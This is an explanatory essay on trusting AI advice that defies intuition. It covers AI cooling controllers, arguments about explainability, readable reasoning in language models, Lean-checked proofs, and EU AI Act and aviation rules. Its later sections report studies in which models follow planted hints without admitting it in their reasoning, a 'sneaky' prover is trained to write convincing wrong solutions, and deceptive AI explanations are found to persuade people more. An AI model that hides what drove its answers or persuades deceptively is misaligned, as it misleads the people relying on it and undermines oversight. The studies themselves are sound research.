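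Gamble and Gao report that savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These are also company figures, and the baseline is the sites' past performance, so other changes at the sites may have contributed. The Uptime Institute, which studies the data-centre industry, warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve.

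### Limits on results instead of methods

Operators give the AI a list of safety limits, and it discards any action that would break them or that it has low confidence in. The site's control system then checks the chosen action against a second set of limits. If the AI breaks a limit anyway, or an operator takes over, control passes smoothly back to conventional rules.

These limits can rule out dangerous results, such as water that is too warm, without ruling out unfamiliar ways of avoiding them. A recognisability rule might well have excluded the unusually cold winter water. But Gamble and Gao say they deliberately limited the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

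Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain in more detail how a similar algorithm controlled cooling in two commercial facilities. At each step it generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 limits on what the equipment may do. Ten neural networks then predict how much energy each combination would use and whether it would break any of 24 further limits, on readings such as water temperature. The networks have the same design but different random starting points, so the spread of their predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty. For a reading that must not exceed u, a combination survives only if

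μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction and σ the spread. If the limit is 45°F, a prediction of 44.5 with a spread of 0.3 passes. A prediction of 44.2 with a spread of 1.0 fails, although it is lower. The system usually picks the surviving combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tries a promising combination that it is less sure about, to learn from the result.

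This check catches a mistake only when the networks' predictions differ. If all ten make the same error, the spread is small and a bad action can pass. Similarly, KataGo could give a confident evaluation of a group that was about to be captured.

### Trials in two commercial facilities

One facility was a university campus, and the other contained shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In each, the AI and a rule-based controller from Trane, which supplies building-management systems, took turns by the day for three months. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. In one trial described in detail, the AI stayed within the limits about as often as the rule-based controller did.

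This is better evidence than a comparison with past performance, although the researchers worked for the companies that built the system. It is also direct evidence about unconventional decisions, because the AI could save energy only where it chose differently from the rules. The trial measured the combined value of those choices, so it can't show that each one was good.

The facility managers expected the AI to match the existing controller within a few weeks. Their main task was to specify the limits, which was hard because they could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable but had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that the old controller was already taking, so the engineers worked with Trane to relax them. Limits that are too strict can exclude good decisions,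 just as an operator's veto can.

A building operator had to flip a switch before the AI could take control, and Trane or the developers could turn it off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Luo and colleagues don't report how much the managers trusted the AI or how often discomfort led anyone to turn it off. They had the system predict energy use over a fixed period, partly because managers find that easier to understand than a calculation that gives the future gradually less weight.

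### What the engineers needed to understand

The operators did not need an explanation of each action, but the engineers still had to find out what the model had learned. Early versions predicted energy use well without using the settings they were supposed to choose. The old rules had kept many settings the same throughout the records, so the model could predict accurately from the weather and other conditions alone. As with the asthma rule, accuracy on past records did not show that the model could predict the effects of acting differently.

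To detect this fault, the engineers changed one setting at a time and compared the model's predicted effect with what experts and past data suggested. For example, running two chillers instead of one should waste energy when demand is low and save it when demand is high. The engineers combined a few dozen such relationships into a score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. A model that had correctly learned an exception to expert belief would have scored worse, but the engineers reduced that risk by checking the experts' expectations against the data.

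One of the system's choices would have looked like an obvious mistake to an operator. The plant's water had to be no warmer than 45°F (about 7°C), but the system set a chiller to 47°F. The chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one, so this setting produced water that measured 45°F on the main thermometer. A one-sentence explanation would have justified the choice, but if the main thermometer was accurate, the choice was acceptable without one because the water met the limit. If the main thermometer was the one that had drifted, the water was too warm, and a check that relied on that thermometer would have missed the problem.

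### Adoption since the trials

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the two trials as field experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout. Uptime Institute (2025) describes Google's autonomous system for data centres as in live use, with savings of up to 30%, and says Meta also uses AI to adjust its cooling. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026), a post on the data-centre company Equinix's own blog, says the company uses AI to make small airflow adjustments within safe ranges.

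Many operators remain reluctant to let AI control their equipment. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* asked operators which decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI. While 71% would let it analyse sensor data and alarms, only 31% would let it control settings such as cooling temperatures within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. For changes to how equipment is configured, the figure was 16%. The question didn't specify a type of AI, and Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues suspect that reports about consumer chatbots influenced the answers. They add that companies with relevant experience rarely publish their results, for fear of helping competitors, so other operators have little chance to be persuaded by good ones.

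Returning to ordinary control also requires people who can still run the plant or maintain its rules. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) says there are valid concerns about how AI tools will affect staff performance. Operators who seldom run the equipment themselves may be least prepared to take over from the AI.

### Trusting a source without an explanation

Some philosophers argue that a decision nobody can explain can still deserve trust if its source is reliable. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out three versions of this argument and then criticises them.

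London (2019) points out that doctors often use treatments without a theory of why they work. Aspirin was sold for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. He argues that when the underlying causes are poorly understood, choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can harm patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests.

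Durán and Jongsma (2021) base their version on reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it. On this view, a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because it comes from a reliable dosing system. Reliability here depends not only on test scores but also on how people build, check and maintain the system, and on whether its inputs are relevant. Buijsman notes that a program meant to detect criminality from faces would fail this standard even if it scored well, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

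In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan considers three reasons for demanding explanations. The first is that explanations justify belief in an output, and she gives the reliabilist answer. The second is that they expose discrimination, and she replies that comparing outcomes across groups can do this without looking inside the model. The third is that people need explanations to reconcile the AI's judgement with their own, and she thinks they only need to know which facts the AI considered. Buijsman doubts this, because lists of influential facts have done little to improve decisions in experiments. But forecasters in the retail research made better adjustments when they knew which inputs the algorithm used, so Krishnan's suggestion may work when the person has relevant information that the AI lacks.

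These arguments don't by themselves cover counterintuitive decisions, because a system with high overall accuracy can still be wrong in most of its disagreements with a competent operator. The cooling trials partly addressed this by measuring the results when the AI departed from the usual rules.

### Objections to relying on reliability

A system's track record reflects past conditions, which may change. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the 47°F setting would have produced water 2°F too warm. Luo and colleagues retrained their model daily partly because of such changes, and the temperature limits gave further protection. Many systems have neither safeguard. In an experiment by Spatola (2024) that Buijsman describes, people solved puzzles with a chatbot whose accuracy later dropped. Those who had seen only its answers kept relying on it as much as before. Buijsman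 thinks explanations reduce the risk of such overreliance.

His main objection is that a tool's accuracy doesn't determine how well a person decides with its help. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements with the system. Dell'Acqua (2022) found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters, who did worse and put in less effort with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate.

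Both results count against judging a system by its accuracy alone, but neither shows that explanations would have helped. Buijsman accepts that explanations have had little effect in most experiments. He argues that they failed to make people understand the system, so the experiments say little about what real understanding would do. He may be right, but that leaves the benefit of explanations mostly unproven. He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better final results, those results give no reason to avoid using it. Google took a different approach and removed operators from the individual decisions.

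A third objection is that people owe each other explanations. Someone who loses a job or a benefit may accept every fact in the file but want to dispute the reasoning, which they can't do if nobody knows what it was. Buijsman cites several philosophers on this point. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to defend their own interests, and Vaassen that they need them to shape their lives. Chan argues that respecting patients' dignity requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis. Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others need explanations to do so legitimately. These arguments still apply if an AI system gets better results on average. Publishing a system's goals and error rates would help people challenge the system as a whole, but not a mistake in their own case.

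### Why cooling suits this approach

Hardly anyone needs a reason for a chiller's water temperature, so the third objection largely doesn't apply to cooling. Reliability is also unusually easy to establish, because meters show the result within minutes and operators can usually reverse a poor setting before it does damage.

Frequent decisions also make it easier to test a controller's reliability. If a controller makes n decisions without a failure, and the decisions are independent, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 decisions therefore takes about 3,000 decisions without a failure. A controller that acts every five minutes makes that many in eleven days. The test would probably need to run longer, because decisions made in the same weather are not independent, and performance in a mild autumn is weak evidence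 of performance in a heatwave.

Even in cooling, Luo and colleagues did not let the AI make some slower decisions. Chillers could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so hand-written rules determined how many should run. The AI also did not control the order in which chillers took turns, because that order could change only every few weeks and its effects took too long to learn.

Decisions to send pneumonia patients home are much harder to test this way, because a death may come days later and is irreversible. A limit such as "never send home anyone with low blood oxygen" would help, but an asthmatic patient could arrive with normal blood oxygen and deteriorate that night. London's comparison with medicines is also weaker here. Good evidence for a medicine with an unknown mechanism comes from trials that compare patients who receive it with patients who don't. The pneumonia project's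 neural networks had passed only a test on old records, in which the false asthma rule counted as correct. If an opaque model improved patients' survival in such a trial, the comparison would be much stronger.

Where such evidence is missing or people are owed reasons, Buijsman recommends giving opaque AI a role that leaves a person able to explain the final decision. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI examined the images independently, and either could send a woman for further tests. Doctors could use those tests to explain the eventual diagnosis, but a woman flagged only by the AI could not learn why she had been called back. Buijsman also describes an insurer that avoids this problem. Its AI approves straightforward claims, and the company regularly checks those claims. The AI passes all others to employees, who assess them without its advice, so anyone whose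 claim is rejected can ask the person who rejected it for the reason.

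## Language models: readable reasoning, accuracy and persuasion

Unlike a cooling controller, which gives no reasons for its settings, a language model can produce reasons in ordinary sentences. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write more text. Many current models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. An operator who gets a surprising answer can read this reasoning to see how the model reached it, if the text is readable and describes what actually led to the answer.

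Writing out intermediate results can also improve the model's final answer, because each new word depends on the words before it, much as scratch paper helps a person with long division. But reasoning that helps the model isn't always clear to a reader. Developers have to decide whether training should reward only the answer or also the readability of the reasoning.

### Rewarding only the answer

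*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. The developers rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place, but not for what the reasoning said. During training, its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

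The developers justified this freedom with an argument familiar from AlphaGo Zero, that copying human reasoning caps a model's performance at the level of the human examples. They first trained their next model, R1, on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, then rewarded correct answers as before. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly more than R1-Zero. R1 also had extra training stages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of readability, but its high score suggests that starting from human-like examples doesn't cap performance very strictly.

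Newer models still often write odd prose. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Users have responded with tools that translate such sentences into plain English. A shift in what a word means is harder to notice. In another of the paper's examples, a small model trained only for correct answers wrote about the cost of a dog when the relevant figure was the cost of grooming it. A reader who took the words literally would look for a price that the problem never gave.

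### The cost of sticking to one language

To stop R1 from mixing languages, its developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language:

language reward = words in the intended language / all words

The developers tested a reward for consistent language on a smaller model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, and performance was about the same in mathematics but slightly worse in coding. The developers accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read.

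Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured a larger loss using a different method. They gave 500 mathematics problems in Chinese to the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses. When they blocked English words, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems. Some of the switches to English had been useful. For example, "undefined" is short and precise, while one Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless".

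On problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, however, blocking English raised accuracy. Li and colleagues think the model tended to switch to English even though it reasoned better in Chinese on these problems. A rule that makes the text more readable can therefore also improve accuracy by preventing such switches.

Blocking words in a finished model probably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making reasoning readable. That model had already learned to reason in both languages when one was blocked, whereas DeepSeek's model could adapt to the language reward during training. But *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found more mixing on harder tasks and in scientific subjects, so the loss may be larger than average on difficult problems. Neither test measures readability in general, since reasoning written entirely in English can still be impossible to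 follow.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested whether people could check a model's reasoning. They first trained a model only to get grade-school mathematics problems right. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. They made nearly twice as many errors as with solutions from a model trained less for correctness, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

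Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, estimated whether each was right. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be right, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that got the same rating. Training the verifier on the sneaky solutions made a trick that had worked in one round less likely to work in the next. To keep earning rewards, the helpful prover had to write solutions that the verifier could tell apart from clever wrong ones.

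The sneaky role matters because rewarding a model only for being convincing could simply teach it to persuade. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model without that role, people did not become significantly better at judging its solutions, though this was a pilot study with design flaws. With both roles, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before this training, and more of them were correct.

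But this model gained only about half as much accuracy as the one that trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two at 60% and 80%. An operator who accepts every answer is clearly better off with the less readable model. To see when the readable one is better, suppose that operators correct every error they notice and never reject a right answer. Let c be the share of errors they notice with the readable model and d the share with the other. The readable model gives better final results if

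0.6 + 0.4c > 0.8 + 0.2d

which simplifies to c > (1 + d)/2. Even if operators notice none of the less readable model's errors, they must notice more than half of the readable model's errors for it to be worth using. If they notice 40% of the other model's errors, they must notice more than 70% of the readable one's.

### Separating the solution from the write-up

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that their result is too pessimistic, because the model had to use the same text to solve the problem and to make the answer easy to check. They suggest letting one model solve the problem however it can and training another to write up the solution. Kim and Lee built such a pair from small models. They trained the second, which they call a translator, to keep the first model's answer but make the solution easier for a verifier to check.

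| Model | Correct on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same model with a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found its solutions easier to check. The single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. The models were also old and weak by 2026 standards.

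A translated solution is an after-the-fact explanation. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the same final answer, which is a much weaker standard than requiring it to report how the first model found that answer. The difference hardly matters in mathematics, because a valid derivation shows that the answer is right however the first model reached it. But it is very important in medical diagnosis, where a translator could write a sensible argument for a conclusion that the first model had drawn from the patient's postcode.

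Training for correctness doesn't always make reasoning much harder to read. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that this training lowered readability scores by only 2.1 points, while training for faithfulness raised them by 1.5. But a language model gave these scores, and it may be able to follow text that people can't.

### A proof that limits on language cost accuracy

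Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on how far a model's language may drift from human language lowers the best accuracy it can reach. They define drift as the average, over prompts x, of the divergence

D(P(reasoning, answer | x) ‖ π(reasoning, answer | x))

where P gives the probability that a person would write a particular piece of reasoning and answer, and π gives the probability that the model would. The divergence is zero if the two match exactly, and it grows without limit as the model stops producing things that people sometimes write.

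This result sounds stronger than the earlier inequality for Go, which allowed for restrictions that cost nothing. But the definition covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose that people get a problem right 80% of the time, and that a model writes exactly the same reasoning as people do but gets the answer wrong with probability w. Its drift is then

0.8 ln(0.8 / (1 − w)) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / w)

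This is 0 when the model is wrong as often as people are (w = 0.2), 0.43 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 0.88 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. It grows without bound as w approaches zero. A limit on drift would therefore force this model to make mistakes, even though every line of its reasoning reads as if a person had written it.

Sullivan and Koller are aware of this and reply that if the same reasoning leads people to a wrong answer and the model to a right one, its meaning must have changed. That is plausible for problems that nearly everyone gets wrong, but less so for those where people just make arithmetic slips. They also leave open how much a limit on drift would reduce accuracy in practice, and expect some tasks to need very little drift. The proof is therefore poor evidence that keeping reasoning readable greatly reduces accuracy, and the experiments are a better guide.

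### Text for training and text for people

Developers often train a small model on the written reasoning of a larger one. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of training text: R1's raw reasoning, summaries of it, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and correct steps from a simple algorithm. The trained models answered questions about which events in a person's life happened at the same time. R1's raw reasoning produced the highest accuracy in three of the four small models.

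The researchers also showed each kind of text to 25 people, who rated it on five-point scales.

| Text | "I could follow each step" | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| R1's raw reasoning | 3.46 | 4.58 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.04 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.42 |
| Steps from the algorithm | 4.84 | 2.42 |

The algorithm's steps were the easiest to follow but the least useful of the four for training. This doesn't show that clarity made them less useful, because R1's reasoning also contained much more material than the summaries, which had to stay under 100 words. The ratings measured how clear the text seemed, not whether it helped anyone notice a wrong answer.

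Bhambri and colleagues recommend using the raw reasoning only to improve performance and giving users a separate explanation. OpenAI's gpt-oss models already produce a summary for people alongside the raw reasoning. Separating the two removes much of the conflict between accuracy and readability, but the text operators read may then leave out important parts of the raw reasoning.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

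Researchers usually can't tell what caused a model's answer, but they can introduce a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model's answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation of the answer should mention it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged its influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests found rates as low as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

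Users often see only the final answer and its justification, so *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined the reasoning and the visible answer separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The figure for both can be calculated from the other three.

| Where the text mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.3% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
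| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who read only the visible answer would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for a user who also read the reasoning. Both figures may be too high, because Young searched for words related to the hint, and a text can mention a hint without admitting that it decided the answer.

Planted hints are artificial, so these rates don't show how often ordinary explanations omit something important. But a similar omission could occur in practice. If a referral letter includes another doctor's guess at the diagnosis, a model might adopt the guess but justify it entirely by the patient's symptoms. A doctor reading the justification would think that two independent judgements agreed, when the model had copied the guess.

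Readers can also misjudge reasoning that omits nothing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning contributed to the answer, then tested whether the important steps could be identified from the text alone. They could be identified reasonably well when the answer was wrong but hardly at all when it was right. An operator who wants to learn from surprising advice that turned out well may therefore focus on a step that seems decisive but made little difference. Illegible passages may also matter more than they appear to. Sullivan and Koller cite a study by Jose (2025) in which models performed considerably worse when the illegible parts of their reasoning were removed.

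### Explanations that persuade

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, studied how an AI's explanations affect what people believe. The 1,192 participants each judged news headlines or trivia statements with both honest and deceptive help from an AI. Some saw only its verdict on each item, while others also saw an explanation. Participants were more likely to believe a deceptive verdict when it came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

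The second result doesn't necessarily mean that false arguments are more convincing in themselves. If 70 of 100 people already believe a true headline, an honest explanation can change the minds of only the other 30, while a deceptive one can change up to 70. The experiment also used explanations that were meant to deceive, which may be more persuasive than the reasons a model gives for an ordinary mistake. Still, the result shows that people can't tell from an explanation's fluency whether the answer is right.

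*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) looked for features of a response that help people decide when to rely on it. The researchers first listened to people thinking aloud as they used a language model, then ran a controlled experiment that varied the features they had identified. They recommend providing accurate, relevant sources and highlighting inconsistencies in the response, but say designers should test both with users first.

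Both measures give people a way to check an answer, which a persuasive explanation lacks. A source lets them compare the answer with information the model didn't write. An inconsistency shows even a reader who doesn't know the subject that something is wrong. If a response gives a drug's maximum dose as 40 mg in one sentence and 60 mg in another, at least one figure must be false. Inconsistencies also helped the human evaluators of loan applications overrule flawed recommendations. Training a model to write more smoothly could therefore do harm if it removed the contradictions but left the errors.

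### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can sometimes accept a surprising result without trusting the explanation. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A long argument can read well and still contain one false step that only a few specialists may be able to find.

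That summer, OpenAI released solutions to ten more open problems with a different kind of evidence. According to the announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model also wrote each argument in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step so that a small, well-tested program can check it against the rules of logic. If any step doesn't follow, the program rejects the proof, however plausible it looks.

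OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model generated the mathematical arguments, while its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. The company also released the model's narration of its thinking for each solution. The narration may well leave out what actually led the model to an argument, as the experiments with hints suggest, but that would not affect whether the theorem is true.

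A Lean proof also makes the model's track record less important. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. That omission would matter to someone deciding whether to trust the model's next unchecked answer, but it doesn't weaken the proofs that passed, because Lean checks each one separately.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 with natural numbers gives 0, so a careless statement can be easy to prove but mean something quite different from the original problem. A mathematician must read the statement and its definitions closely, but this usually takes much less work than checking the whole proof.

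A valid proof may also leave mathematicians with little idea of why the result holds or how to use the method elsewhere. They still need a readable manuscript to learn this, but they can accept the result first and take their time understanding it.

The earlier formula for disagreements also applies to an operator who accepts only advice that comes with a checked proof. If the formal statements are right, the operator accepts no wrong advice, so b is 0, and a is the share of right advice that comes with a proof. The share decided correctly is then qa + (1 − q). With q = 0.8, accepting everything would give 80% correct decisions, so insisting on proofs does better only if more than 75% of the system's right advice comes with one. But the formula counts all errors equally, and mathematicians usually consider publishing a false theorem much worse than leaving a true one unproved for longer.

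Only some of the results in OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 have machine-checked proofs, and the company warned that the others may contain errors. Mathematicians who want to build on an unchecked result have to read the argument themselves or wait for someone to formalise it. Outside mathematics, operators can rarely wait for an argument to be formalised.

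## Laws and aviation rules that require explanation

In most of the earlier cases, developers or companies chose whether their AI systems would give reasons, but EU legislators and regulators are starting to make part of that choice for them. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The EU's aviation regulator is working on separate rules for AI in cockpits and control rooms.

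### What operators must be told under the AI Act

The Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Operators usually work for a deployer. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could change it and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

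These facts describe the system as a whole. For individual decisions, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A provider whose system gives no explanations may therefore be able to comply, depending on how strictly courts read the general transparency requirement.

Accuracy figures for different kinds of case could still help with counterintuitive advice. If a model is right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time for patients over 85, a doctor knows to be more suspicious of its advice for those patients. But Article 13 doesn't require providers to report how often the system is right when it disagrees with a competent operator, which is the figure that matters most. To measure it, a provider would need experts to judge the test cases before seeing the system's answers.

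The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, notice unexpected performance and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any situation, and the provider must enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

Article 14 contains a warning about over-reliance but none about under-reliance, although operators who were suspicious of a good system got the worst results in the earlier model. A court could perhaps still treat rejecting good advice as one of the risks to health or safety that oversight is supposed to reduce.

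The duty to make operators aware of automation bias may also achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty is hard to enforce. A provider can easily put a warning in the manual, but it is much harder to establish afterwards whether an operator had it in mind when accepting a particular recommendation.

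### Limits on what a system may decide

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act mostly require information and human control. They don't forbid a system from recommending something no expert would have chosen, but they could indirectly narrow its choices, as any duty to explain could.

Article 14 bars deployers of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In effect, deployers can use only matches that people can recognise for themselves. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

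Some invented numbers show what this does. Suppose a system produces 80 right matches and 20 wrong ones, and each checker confirms 90% of the right matches and 30% of the wrong ones. One checker would let through 72 right matches and 6 wrong ones. If two checkers make independent mistakes, both will confirm

- right matches: 0.9 × 0.9 × 80 ≈ 65
- wrong matches: 0.3 × 0.3 × 20 ≈ 2

The second checker rejects about seven correct matches and about four wrong ones. That lowers accuracy, but it is a reasonable trade-off if a wrong match means that security guards detain an innocent person. In practice the benefit would probably be smaller, because two people viewing the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistakes.

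The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for products already subject to EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices. So there is no evidence yet of how operators behave under these duties.

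### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes into far more detail about what an operator should see, mainly in a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The paper separates explanations for engineers and investigators from "operational" explanations for pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers. How much operational explanation a system needs depends on its authority.

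| Level | Role of the AI | One of EASA's examples | Explanation needed during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | Checking an aircraft's climb for conflicts | Nothing beyond existing design guidance |
| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Suggesting a diversion | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | Does a fixed share of the work | Detecting and resolving conflicts | Enough to cooperate |
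| 2B | Works out a shared plan with a person | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate over the plan |
| 3A | Acts alone unless a person overrides it | Several drones under one supervisor | Enough to override it when needed |
| 3B | Acts with no operator | Fully autonomous flight | None |

The need for explanation grows with the system's authority, but disappears once there is no operator to explain decisions to. Google's cooling system moved partway toward that point when its operators stopped judging individual actions.

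For each relevant output, the developer should work out whether the operator needs an explanation. If one is needed, it must be clear and help the operator "assess the appropriateness of the decision / action". The explanation might include the system's goal, the facts and data sources it used, or the trade-off it made. This is a good standard because an explanation that led a controller to reject bad advice would meet it.

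EASA wants shorter explanations when time is limited or the operator is experienced. It also suggests that operators who trust the system may need less detail, which is more doubtful because a controller who trusts a system too much would then get the least help in noticing its mistakes. Elsewhere, EASA treats winning the operator's trust as a purpose of explanation, although it recognises that a warning about a malfunction will not increase trust.

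Explanations should come before any action that affects how the operation is carried out, with more detail available on request. In an emergency, they can wait until after it ends. EASA also counts what operators learn in training as "latent" explanation, because it helps them work out for themselves why the system did something.

### A surprising recommendation to a controller

Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same altitude, and the controller would turn the eastbound one to pass behind the northbound one. The system recommends turning the northbound one instead, because the controller's turn would put the eastbound aircraft on course to meet a third aircraft nine minutes later, in the next sector.

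This system fits level 1B because the controller makes the decision. If it sent the instruction to the aircraft itself, under supervision, it would fit level 2A. In both cases, the developer has to decide what explanation a recommended turn needs. EASA doesn't single out advice that contradicts the operator, though it mentions that whether a result is expected can influence trust. A developer could therefore explain every turn in the same format, with no more detail for unexpected turns than for routine ones.

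A good explanation here would be "avoids third aircraft in 9 min", with that aircraft highlighted on the screen so the controller can check it at a glance. EASA's list of possible contents also includes the weight the system gave to each factor, but these weights would fail EASA's test of relevance because a controller couldn't use them to judge the turn.

The explanation has to be short because reading takes time. Two aircraft flying at 450 knots on a collision course at right angles get about 2.65 nautical miles closer in 15 seconds, more than half the 5-mile minimum distance between them. The predicted paths and other details should therefore appear only if the controller asks for them. If the conflict were a minute away, EASA's guidance would allow the developer to withhold even the short reason until afterwards, and the controller would have to decide whether to follow the odd advice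 without it.

EASA also asks developers to ensure that explanations are valid, but the objective includes no method for showing this. Suppose a neural network chose the turn, and a separate program then searched for a justification and found the third aircraft. The explanation would be true but not faithful, meaning that it would not describe how the network made its choice. This hardly matters to the controller, who can see the third aircraft, but it could mislead an engineer trying to learn how the network makes choices.

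Under the guidance, the controller should get a warning that the system is operating in unsafe conditions if the sector holds far more traffic than the system was designed for. This warning may be the most useful part of the guidance for catching bad advice, because in the experiment with flat prices, a note that a flat was unusual removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's formula.

EASA's guidance on explanation does not forbid the northbound turn merely for looking strange. The controller may still reject the turn, and the MAHALO trials suggest that an explanation can make rejection more likely when the advice goes against a controller's habits.

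### The status of the aviation rules

EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. It also notes that the EU regulation on air traffic management has no human factors requirements for equipment design. EU aviation rules therefore don't yet entitle controllers to an explanation.

EASA is preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications that would bring the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation was to last three months. A second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation regulations, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August.

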